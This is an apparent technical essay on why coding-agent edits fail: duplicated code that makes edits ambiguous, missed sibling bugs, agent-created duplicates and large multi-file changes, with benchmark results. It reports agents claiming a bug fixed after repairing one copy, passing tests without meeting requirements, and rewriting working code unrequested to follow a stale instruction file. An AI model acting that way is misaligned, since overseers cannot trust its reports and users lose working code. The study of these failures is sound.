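checkout/total.py:219:    discount = coupon.percent / 100
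checkout/total.py:226:    discount = coupon.percent / 100
checkout/total.py:233:    discount = coupon.percent / 100
checkout/total.py:240:    discount = coupon.percent / 100
checkout/total.py:247:    discount = coupon.percent / 100
checkout/total.py:254:    discount = coupon.percent / 100
```

The matches differ only in their line numbers, which don't show which one belongs to bank transfers. Semantic search would do little better, since the six handlers would have nearly equal embeddings. The model can repeat the search with `-B 2` to also print the two lines before each match, which include the function names. A full Python error report would have included the function name and line number, but users often paste only the last line.

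Six matches fit within any harness's output limit, but the results of a broader search might not. If the model searched the whole program for `percent` and got 600 matches of 25 tokens each, Codex would cut 5,000 of the 15,000 tokens from the middle, and all six handlers could be in the part it cut.

Repeated names can also crowd out other search results. When Lin and colleagues added comments listing the functions each function calls, the names of heavily used functions appeared in so many places that they could hide others in a search. They therefore suggest that comments in large projects list only a function's callers. They also found that grep alone often can't distinguish similarly named functions.

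### An edit that matches six times

The agent decides to treat a missing coupon as no discount:

```
    discount = coupon.percent / 100 if coupon else 0
```

Suppose six handlers contain the same line, and an agent needs to change it in one of them. If the agent quotes only that line, the harness finds six matches and refuses the edit. Quoting more lines helps only if one of them differs between the handlers.

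| Quoted text | Lines | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| The discount line | 1 | 6 |
| One line more on each side | 3 | 6 |
| The two lines above and the discount line | 3 | 1 |
| Two lines more on each side | 5 | 1 |

The nearest lines that differ are the `def` and `return` lines, each two lines away. If the nearest differing line is *d* lines away, the model has to quote *d* + 1 lines, or 2*d* + 1 if it adds lines evenly on both sides.

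Tool instructions often set a fixed minimum amount of context instead. *Edit*, one such tool description, requires at least three to five lines before and after the change. That is enough for these handlers but not for longer ones with ten identical lines on either side of the change. The instructions on git.secluded.site are better suited to repeated code because they tell the model to count the matches first, then gather enough context to single out one.

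Even if the quoted text appears only once, it can be the wrong text to edit. If the model quotes three lines beginning with `def pay_by_card`, the harness finds one match and edits the card handler, while bank transfers keep failing. A harness that edits the first of several matches would make the same mistake even if the model made no error.

Loose matching is also riskier in repetitive code. If the model slightly misquotes the transfer handler, the best match has only a small lead over the next, because any two of the handlers score above 0.9 against each other on the similarity measure OpenDev uses. Althoubi's program, Robust-Apply, requires a lead of 0.20, so it would almost always reject the edit.

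Some tools let the model change every match instead of quoting more text. This option is named `replace_all` in the tool described in Docs.rs' *claude-agent 0.2.25*. For this bug, one short call with `replace_all` repairs five handlers. But suppose customers who pay by invoice have agreed on a price in advance, so an expired coupon should stop the order until an employee has checked it. Before the edit, the crash stopped these orders. Afterward, the shop sends an invoice for the full price, and no error appears.

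### How often is the quoted text ambiguous?

*Copy-as-Decode* tested edit formats without a model. For each of 97 edits with known answers, a program compared the old and new versions, wrote the change as a search/replace edit, applied it, and checked whether the result was the correct file.

| Kind of text | Edits | Average length of the text | Correct file restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose documents | 31 | 695 tokens | 25 (81%) |
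| Python functions | 33 | 54 tokens | 31 (94%) |
| JavaScript functions | 33 | 104 tokens | 30 (91%) |

In all 11 failures, the search text occurred more than once, and the program that applied the edit changed the first match. A harness that requires exactly one match would have rejected all 11 edits instead of producing incorrect files.

The Python texts averaged only about five lines, yet two of the 33 edits were ambiguous. Files of several hundred lines offer many more chances for a repeat. However, these figures don't measure the failure rate of real agents, because a program chose the quoted text and did not add lines until it was unique. A model can include the function's name in the quote, and it can try again after a refusal.

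The limited evidence from real agents suggests that ambiguous quotations are a minor cause of failed edits. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) lists them among nine wasteful patterns in a sample of 600 SWE-agent and OpenHands runs on SWE-bench Verified. In Sweep's figures, only about 3% of search/replace edits failed for any reason other than missing text. None of the 20 failures that nwyin examined seems to have involved repeated text.

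Kim and colleagues also concluded that such errors are rare on SWE-bench. But they found no messages about missing text in the logs either, so they may have searched for the wrong words.

### Repairing one copy and leaving five

Suppose the agent quotes enough text and repairs `pay_by_transfer`. It runs a test for bank transfers, which passes, and reports that it has fixed the bug. Checkout still crashes when a customer with an expired coupon pays by card.

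People make this mistake too. *Fix One, Miss Another* (2026) describes a case in the MariaDB database. Developers fixed a crash in NEXTVAL, a command that fetches the next number in a sequence, by making it reject an invalid reference. SETVAL, which sets that number, lacked this check and still crashed on the same reference. The test that came with the fix passed because it covered only NEXTVAL.

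Researchers who study automatic bug repair call such places "siblings", meaning that they contain related mistakes and need similar fixes. In *SiblingRepair*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and found that 14.2% of the developers' fixes that changed several places made similar changes. For 61% of the sibling bugs, the failing tests did not run every sibling.

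An agent that reruns its tests will still find some of those siblings. In one of the bugs, three lines in a mathematics library requested the wrong list of parameters. The failing test crashed at the first line and never reached the other two, so rerunning it after fixing that line could reveal part of what was missing. Rerunning tests helps less with the coupon handlers, because a test of bank transfers never calls the card handler.

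There are individual cases of agents leaving a copy broken, but apparently no count of how often it happens. *WideSWE* (2026) tests changes that span several projects. In one task, an agent had to make the same change to the Python and Ruby libraries of Sentry, an error-tracking service. It changed two of the places where the Python library connects to other software and a shared helper in the Ruby library, but missed other places in the same projects that needed the change.

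*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) ran four agents on 404 bugs whose fixes change several places. For 75% of the bugs, Codex edited every file that the developers had edited. Claude Code did so for 66%, Gemini CLI for 49% and Qwen Code for 40%. The files they missed may not have contained copies. Agents can also miss copies without lowering these percentages, since an agent that repaired only one of six payment handlers in one file would still have edited the right file.

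When the same bug appears in six handlers, a benchmark's hidden tests may check only one of them, so an agent that fixes that one may get the same credit as an agent that fixes all six.

### Duplicates that agents write

Agents also create new copies. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review) from agents and people, using 617 from one Python project, crewAI. It used embeddings to measure how similar each new function was to every function already in the project, then scored each pull request by the highest similarity found. Agents averaged 0.29 and people 0.15.

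The gap may overstate how much agents copy. A pull request with more new functions is more likely to get a high score, even if each function is just as original. High similarity also doesn't prove that a function was unnecessary, and the comparison covers only one project. In a larger set of Python pull requests, reviewers reacted with less anger and disgust to agents' work than to people's, which suggests that they didn't notice the repetition or didn't mind it.

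One explanation is that agents fail to find the code they should reuse. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* by giving agents 75 chains of five related tasks in five Python libraries. Each task began in a new session, but the code from earlier tasks stayed in the project. The requests described the desired behavior and listed the functions the agent had written in earlier tasks, but didn't name the library functions that would help.

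The researchers counted an existing function as rewritten if the new code did not call it but called at least 80% of the functions that it calls. They ran four models in two harnesses, and these are the averages:

| | At the start | At the fifth task |
|---|---|---|
| Useful library functions the agent looked at | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Its own earlier functions that it reused | 83.9% (second task) | 69.1% |
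| Chains with at least one rewritten function so far | 13.8% | 50.8% |

The last row can only rise, because a chain that contains a duplicate keeps it. But half of the chains had at least one by the fifth task, while the share of tests that passed barely changed. Duplicates were much less common with DeepSeek-v4.1-flash. Averaged over the five tasks, 17% to 21% of its chains contained one, compared with 34% to 47% for the other three models.

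Failed searches explain only part of this. Agents were more likely to reuse a library function if they had looked at it. But as they looked at fewer of these functions, their average reuse fell only from about 65% to 61%, probably because they had seen the functions called in their own earlier code. In nearly every combination of model and harness, agents looked at 99% or more of the functions they had written themselves, but still left 14% to 33% unused.

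To see what would help, Ma and colleagues varied what the request told one model, Qwen3.7-plus, about its earlier work.

| Information about earlier tasks | Own functions reused | Chains with a rewritten function by the fifth task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 89.3% |
| A list of functions and what they do | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| The full source code | 29.2% | 94.7% |

A short list of functions more than doubled reuse, while the complete source code did no better than giving the model no information. Only the list came with a request to reuse the functions, so some of the gain may come from that request. However, with the list, the model explored the project less and reused 50.5% of the useful library functions, compared with 58.9% when it had no information.

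Huang and colleagues expect language models to write duplicates that repeat the same logic in different words, unlike a person's copy and paste. If so, these duplicates will rarely make an edit ambiguous but will be harder to find. For example, an agent might add a one-click checkout to `web` with its own version of the discount code and name the variable `voucher`. A search for `coupon.percent` would miss this version, and so would a `replace_all` in `checkout/total.py`.

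### Making the edit land in the right copy

The simplest way to fix an ambiguous edit is to quote more of the surrounding code. In the example, the model needs two more lines to reach the `def` line. It writes them in both the old text and the new, which adds about 40 tokens. If the harness returns the line numbers of all the matches when it rejects the edit, the model can read the match it wants and add the right lines without another search.

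An edit can use line numbers to identify the right copy without quoting any code, but the numbers have to be exact. *Copy-as-Decode* proposes a format in which the model lists the ranges of lines to keep and writes only the new text. When the researcher randomly shifted the ends of those ranges by at most one line, the share of correct results fell from 100% to 15.5%.

A hash of the line's content catches most such shifts, but it can miss some in repetitive code. Suppose a colleague inserts a seventh handler of the same length above the others after the agent has read the file, moving the existing handlers down seven lines. Line 240, which belonged to bank transfers, now holds the identical line from the gift card handler. The hash still matches, so the harness accepts the edit and changes the wrong handler. A tag that also covered the function's name would prevent this.

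Editing by syntax node solves the problem for these handlers because each function has its own name. The model has to add the class name when names repeat, as they did in the 12.7% of name-based edits that went wrong in Althoubi's tests. CodeStruct reduced failed edits for the more capable models, but the logs don't show how many of those failures came from repeated text.

### Reaching the other copies

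A script can change many copies in one step and leave out the exceptions. This command repairs the first five handlers and stops before the one for invoices, which starts at line 252:

```
$ sed -i '217,250 s|coupon.percent / 100|& if coupon else 0|' checkout/total.py
```

The `&` stands for the matched text. `sed` reports success even when it changes nothing, so the agent should count the matches before and after. The agent also needs to have read all six handlers to know that invoices are different.

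For copies that the agent doesn't know about, it has to search again after the repair. The best query is often the cause of the bug instead of the faulty line. The coupon crash happens because `validate_coupon` can return `None`, so the agent should look at every call to it:

```
$ rg -n "validate_coupon\("
```

This finds all six handlers and the one-click checkout in `web`, whatever the variable is called. It would miss a duplicate that does its own check of the coupon's date.

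SiblingRepair, built by Liu, Ren and colleagues, automates such a search. It compares a suspicious line with all the code that any test runs, first by shared words and then by embeddings. It then asks a language model which candidates need the same fix. In the mathematics library, it narrowed 639 places to 73 and then to 24, and the model correctly chose the three faulty lines. SiblingRepair repaired 23 of the sibling bugs in Defects4J, while Hercules, an older tool that searched only the project's history and the code run by failing tests, repaired 4. Hercules also wrote its fixes from templates, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the better search.

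For one bug, the search filter dropped a place that needed the fix because its code looked too different. For another, the model picked an unrelated line that also dealt with invalid numbers. The program recovered from both errors by trying the candidates one at a time and keeping only changes that made the tests get further. It ignores code that no test runs because it can't check changes there, so it would skip any payment handler without a test. An agent could write the missing tests first.

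The most thorough remedy is to remove the duplication. The agent could add one function and have the handlers call it:

```
def discount_rate(coupon):
    return coupon.percent / 100 if coupon else 0
```

If the agent moves the repeated discount code into one shared function, the next change to the discount will need one edit, except in the invoice handler, which keeps its own rule. But the agent has to edit five handlers now for a bug report that mentioned one, and a maintainer may not want a larger change than the report asked for. Sharing the code makes more sense when the same line has already caused a second bug.

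The shared function helps only if later sessions use it. Cursor advises users to ask the agent to show existing patterns before it adds new ones, to avoid duplicates. The results for Qwen3.7-plus suggest that a short list of shared functions, with a line on what each does, would work better than pasting in their code. Someone has to keep that list current, and the agent may look less carefully for anything not on it.

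## Why do large edits fail?

A large edit succeeds only if every part does, so an agent that rarely gets one change wrong will often get at least one of fifty wrong. Agents also tend to stop too soon. In recent tests, they often changed the central code correctly but missed other places that depended on it.

An edit can be large because the agent rewrites one long file, makes many separate changes to one file, or makes one change that affects many files. In the shop program, the agent might translate a 3,000-line file from JavaScript to TypeScript, add a currency to forty functions in `billing/coupons.py`, or change what `validate_coupon` returns, which affects every file that calls it.

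### The arithmetic of many changes

If an edit consists of *n* changes and each succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole edit succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. An edit with fifty changes succeeds 36% of the time if *p* is 98%, and 61% if *p* is 99%.

| Success rate per change | 10 changes | 50 changes | 200 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
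| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

In practice, mistakes tend to occur together. Suppose the agent misunderstands `validate_coupon` in 2% of its runs, gets all fifty callers wrong in those runs, and makes no other mistakes. Each change then succeeds 98% of the time, and so does the whole edit. Most real edits of this size with the same success rate per change would succeed between 36% of the time, the rate if mistakes were independent, and 98%.

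Retries help if the agent notices its failures. If it notices a share *d* of them and tries each of those once more, the success rate per change becomes *p* + (1 − *p*) · *d* · *p*. With *p* at 98%, an agent that notices every failure completes all fifty changes 98% of the time, and one that notices half completes them 60% of the time. The agent always gets an error when an edit is refused, but not when its search misses a call.

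Retrying the whole task helps less than the formula suggests. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) had agents attempt 284 programming tasks three times each. GPT-5.4 in Codex succeeded in 43.5% of its attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would have succeeded all three times on about 8% of the tasks, but it did so on 29.2%. The agent tended to fail the same tasks each time.

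### Long rewrites

Fable 5.2 can write about 12,800 lines in one reply. Translating the whole shop program into another language would take at least 94 replies and cost about $480 in output, so the price alone would not stop a company from trying. But a rewrite can also introduce errors into code that nobody wanted to change. If a model miscopied one line in 10,000, a 3,000-line rewrite would have a 26% chance of containing at least one miscopied line.

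Placeholder comments are another risk. Suppose the model rewrites `order_total` like this:

```
def order_total(basket, code):
    subtotal = sum(item.price for item in basket)
    # ... rest of the function unchanged ...
```

A tool that writes this text to disk deletes the discount and the `return` line. The result is valid Python, so it would pass a syntax check, but the function now returns `None` for every order. Models probably picked up the habit from tutorials and chat answers, where programmers often write such comments in place of code the reader already has. A harness can search new text for these comments and reject a rewrite that makes the file much shorter. Small edits avoid the problem because code the model doesn't mention stays in the file.

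### Many changes to one file

When an agent sends forty edits to `billing/coupons.py` in one reply, it writes them all for the version of the file it has read, but the harness applies them one after another. An edit that uses line numbers targets the wrong lines once an earlier edit has added a line above them, and an edit that quotes text fails if an earlier edit changed that text. For example, if one edit renames the variable `coupon` to `voucher` in a function, a later edit that quotes the old name no longer matches. A harness with loose matching may then change a similar passage elsewhere without reporting an error. Althoubi found this kind of failure to be common in edits with several parts.

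A harness can prevent most of this by finding all forty places in the original file first, refusing edits that overlap, and applying the rest from the bottom of the file up. If two of the forty fail, it should either save nothing or report to the model which two failed. Otherwise, some functions end up with a currency and others don't. The agent can also send one edit at a time, but then the harness re-sends the conversation history forty times.

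### One change across many files

Suppose the shop's developers want `validate_coupon` to return the reason a coupon failed instead of `None`, and thirty files call the function. The agent has to find all thirty, including any that call it by another name. It also can't rely on tests, its best way of checking its work, until it has converted the last file. Before then, part of the program expects the old result and part expects the new one, so tests can fail even when the latest edit is correct.

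*RefactorPlatform* (2026) examined 414 failed runs on Python and Java projects. The main problem was that agents changed a definition without updating everything that referred to it. About 5% of the tasks failed with every combination of model, prompt and search method, including a Django task that required updating the imports in a test file. *RefactorPlatform* concludes that agents need to run the code as they make such changes, and that giving a model the right code is not enough.

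### Results by size of change

BeyondSWE is a benchmark of 500 tasks from 246 projects, designed to go beyond small repairs. Its solutions change an average of 10.9 files and about 1,040 lines, compared with 1.3 files and 11.6 lines on SWE-bench Verified. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 in Codex with its ordinary prompt and with one that encouraged web search.

| Task | Files changed | Lines changed | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to search the web |
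|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug using information from other projects | 4.1 | 191 | 46.2% | 55.2% |
| Fix a bug that needs scientific or engineering knowledge | 4.2 | 158 | 41.7% | 61.1% |
| Adapt a project to a new version of a library | 8.4 | 282 | 44.4% | 48.6% |
| Build a whole project from a description | 26.8 | 3,528 | 61.6% of tests | 61.7% of tests |

The library updates touched twice as many files as the bug fixes but had a similar success rate, so size isn't the only source of difficulty. Web search helped much more with the bug fixes, which suggests that many of them failed because the agent lacked knowledge, while the library updates also failed for other reasons, such as the need to change many places consistently. The last row uses a more generous score, the average share of tests passed. Only two of the fifty projects the agent built passed all their tests.

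In *SWE-Bench ProMax*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. They selected 170 changes that developers had made to 70 projects in seven languages, averaging 11.5 files and 262 lines. GPT-5.2 in OpenHands did best, solving 41.2% of the tasks, while the same model solved 21.8% in mini-SWE-agent. Scores would be higher on everyday refactoring, because the researchers removed simple and single-file tasks.

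The researchers also compared how many files two of the models and the developers changed. The numbers were similar up to about five files, but beyond that the agents changed fewer. About 90% of the developers' changes involved 20 files or fewer, while 90% of the agents' changes involved ten or fewer. Agents often edited the central files correctly but missed necessary changes to calls elsewhere, configuration files, documentation or test data. Failed runs also took more steps, as agents edited, saw tests fail and undid their work, though harder tasks would take more steps anyway.

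Shi and colleagues told the agents exactly what to change. In *CodeTaste* (2026), which they cite, agents that had to work out for themselves what to refactor scored only 7.7% for agreement with the developers.

The 70 refactoring tasks in SWE Atlas range from 35 to 2,073 changed lines. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code solved 48.6% of them and GPT-5.4 in Codex solved 44.3%. Every model did worse as the changes grew, though scores rose slightly above 571 lines because many of the largest tasks were renames that an agent could make in bulk. So a task's difficulty seems to depend more on the number of separate decisions than on the number of lines.

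Raghavendra and colleagues also had a language model check each solution against a list of requirements. Every model passed the tests on 60 to 80% of the tasks, but the share of solutions that met the requirements was 15 to 40 percentage points lower. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to replace two methods of the testing tool k6 with a single new one, but it added the new method and left both old ones in place.

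### Moving a whole project

In *SWE Refactor Bench*, Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to move 20 whole projects to another language, framework, platform or build system, for example from C to Rust. Agents had 6 to 30 hours per project. Eight models, at various effort settings, made 520 attempts.

An attempt had to pass three stages. A language model first checked that the old technology was gone. The new version then had to match the original on every recorded check, averaging about 6,500 per project. Finally, six other agents each had an hour to find a case where the two versions behaved differently.

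| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Did not complete the move, and failed some checks | 150 |
| Did not complete the move, but passed every check | 30 |
| Completed the move, but failed some checks | 252 |
| Completed the move and passed every check, but another agent found a difference | 60 |
| Accepted | 28 |

No attempt succeeded on 13 of the 20 projects. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 5 projects at its best setting, with an average cost of about $75 per project.

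Many attempts came close to passing. Of the 340 that completed the move, 58% passed at least 99% of the checks, but only 26% passed all of them. Eighteen attempts failed exactly one check. When moving a web application from Vue to React, four different models passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks and failed the same one, because they had changed the home page's address, which would break users' bookmarks. Independent errors would hardly ever coincide like that. A development team could fix such a fault by hand, so the 5.4% acceptance rate understates how useful the attempts might be.

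The size of the project mattered less than how much of it the agent had to rewrite. Agents averaged 5.6 points out of 100 when they had to change a project's programming language. They averaged 31.4 when they had to change its build system, which leaves most of the product's code as it was, even though those projects were mostly larger.

These papers predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which would probably do better. On a sample of the SWE Atlas tasks, each Claude Opus release from 4.1 to 4.7 improved on the one before. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations" during testing. This is the company's account of its own work and doesn't show how often such projects succeed.

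### Unfinished and unrequested changes

An agent that makes a large change in steps has to build on its own earlier code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this makes later steps harder. The researchers took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, removed the bodies of the functions involved, and had an agent rewrite them from a description. The agent's version had to pass the project's existing tests. The same model then attempted each original task twice, once starting from its own version and once from the developers' code.

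Agents did worse on their own code than on the developers' in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The average drop was 8.2 points for refactoring and 4.1 for bug fixes. The usual measures of code complexity did not explain the difference, and a better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function checked its input or handled errors. In the shop program, for example, an agent might rewrite `load_coupon` to return `None` for an unknown code where the developers' version raised an error. But such differences directly caused the failing test in only 21% of the cases the researchers traced, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

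Patel and colleagues also had a language model categorize the differences between the agents' code and the developers'. One category was unfinished work, such as an empty function or one that only raises a "not implemented" error. Another was edits to files or functions that the task did not require. The study is weak evidence of how common either problem is, because the existing tests would have screened out most unfinished functions before the second step, and the model applied the extra-edits label only if the code's behavior did not differ.

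Agents don't generally change more lines than people do. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 changed 82% as many lines as the developers did on the same tasks, and GPT-6 Astra changed 85% as many. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 115% as many. A short patch can still contain unrequested changes or lack necessary ones.

An outdated instruction file can lead an agent to make a large change that nobody requested. These files, called `AGENTS.md` in Codex and `CLAUDE.md` in Claude Code, describe a project's conventions, and the harness gives them to the model at the start of each session. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the file asked for one convention and all the code used another. They ran each agent twice on every project, asking it to add a feature.

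Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, rewrote working code to match an outdated file in 20 of 80 runs. These runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20. In one project, Codex replaced a type called `Column` with plain text values, so the tests could no longer import it. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, never rewrote existing code. It mentioned the conflict between the file and the existing code in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file in its new code.

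Xu and Wu attribute this to how models rank their input. The file arrives as an instruction, while code arrives as tool output, which models learn to treat as less authoritative. When they added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation, the rewrites stopped and all 160 runs passed the tests. They built every project to contain a conflict, so the results don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. Outdated files do seem common, though. A survey they cite found that 73.8% of instruction files in 441 company projects had never changed since they were added.

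### Small steps and checkpoints

An agent can often arrange a large change so that the program keeps working throughout. To change what `validate_coupon` returns, it could add a function, `check_coupon`, that returns the new form of the result, and have `validate_coupon` call it and convert the result to the old form. It could then switch the callers one file at a time, run the tests after each, and delete `validate_coupon` at the end. If a test failed, the agent would know to look at the file it had just changed.

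However, the tests also pass if the agent stops halfway, so they can't detect the kind of unfinished work that was common in SWE Atlas, or the 30 migration attempts that passed every check without completing the move. The agent needs to check separately that the edit is complete, for example by searching for the old name and confirming that there are no results.

Saving a checkpoint, usually a Git commit, after each successful step takes almost no time. If a later step goes wrong, the agent can return to the last working version instead of undoing its edits from memory, and it is less likely to lose correct work by overwriting it. Checkpoints help most when the agent works in small steps. If an edit spans thirty files and the program can't run until all of them have changed, there is no working version to save in between.

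### Scripts

For a regular change, the agent can write a script instead of making each edit itself. Suppose the shop's developers want to rename `validate_coupon` in 300 files. Even if each separate edit succeeded 99.9% of the time, there would be a 26% chance of at least one mistake. Two commands can rename it everywhere and check the result:

```
$ rg -lw "validate_coupon" | xargs sed -i 's/\bvalidate_coupon\b/check_coupon/g'
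$ rg -nw "validate_coupon"
```

The first command replaces the name in every file that contains it. The second should print nothing. A mistake in the script would affect every file in the same way, so the agent can usually find it by reading a few of the changed files. The script would also rename an unrelated function with the same name and miss files that `rg` ignores.

The better scores on the largest SWE Atlas tasks fit this explanation, although renames may be easier than other refactoring. *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026) describes combining a language model with deterministic tools, which always produce the same output from the same input. Bloomberg keeps the data and code private, so outside researchers can't repeat the work.

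### Splitting the work

Splitting a large edit among several agents lets them work at the same time and gives each a shorter history, which delays compaction. But the same number of changes still has to succeed. Splitting works best when the parts are independent, such as payment handlers in separate files that all call a finished function. If one agent is still deciding what `validate_coupon` should return while others edit the code that calls it, they may make different assumptions. The tests described here did not compare one agent with several on the same large edit, so they don't show whether splitting helps.

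### Compiler errors as a list of remaining work

In languages such as Java and Rust, the compiler checks that each call matches the function's declared types. After an agent changes a function's type, the compiler reports the calls that no longer match, including those that refer to the function by another name. The agent can fix these and recompile to see what remains, even if compaction has removed the earlier output from its history.

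Python programs can get a similar list from a type checker if the code declares its types. If `validate_coupon` declared that it returns either a coupon or `None`, the checker would report every line that reads `coupon.percent` without first checking for `None`. This would have caught the original checkout bug before it affected any customers.

The list of compiler errors can be too long for the harness to return in full. At 40 tokens each, 2,000 errors take up 80,000 tokens, and Codex would keep only 10,000 of them. The agent should save the output to a file and read it in parts. Some compilers stop at the first group of errors, so more may appear after the agent fixes those. Compilers also don't check configuration files, documentation or names that the program builds from text while it runs.

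The refactoring results don't show a consistent advantage for languages with a compiler. In OpenHands, GPT-5.2 solved 48.3% of the Python tasks in SWE-Bench ProMax, 54.5% of the Rust tasks and 19.2% of the Java tasks. With only 20 to 29 tasks per language, differences between the tasks could hide the compiler's effect. A program can also compile and still behave differently from the original, so an agent translating a project to another language should first record the old program's output and then compare the new program's output with it.
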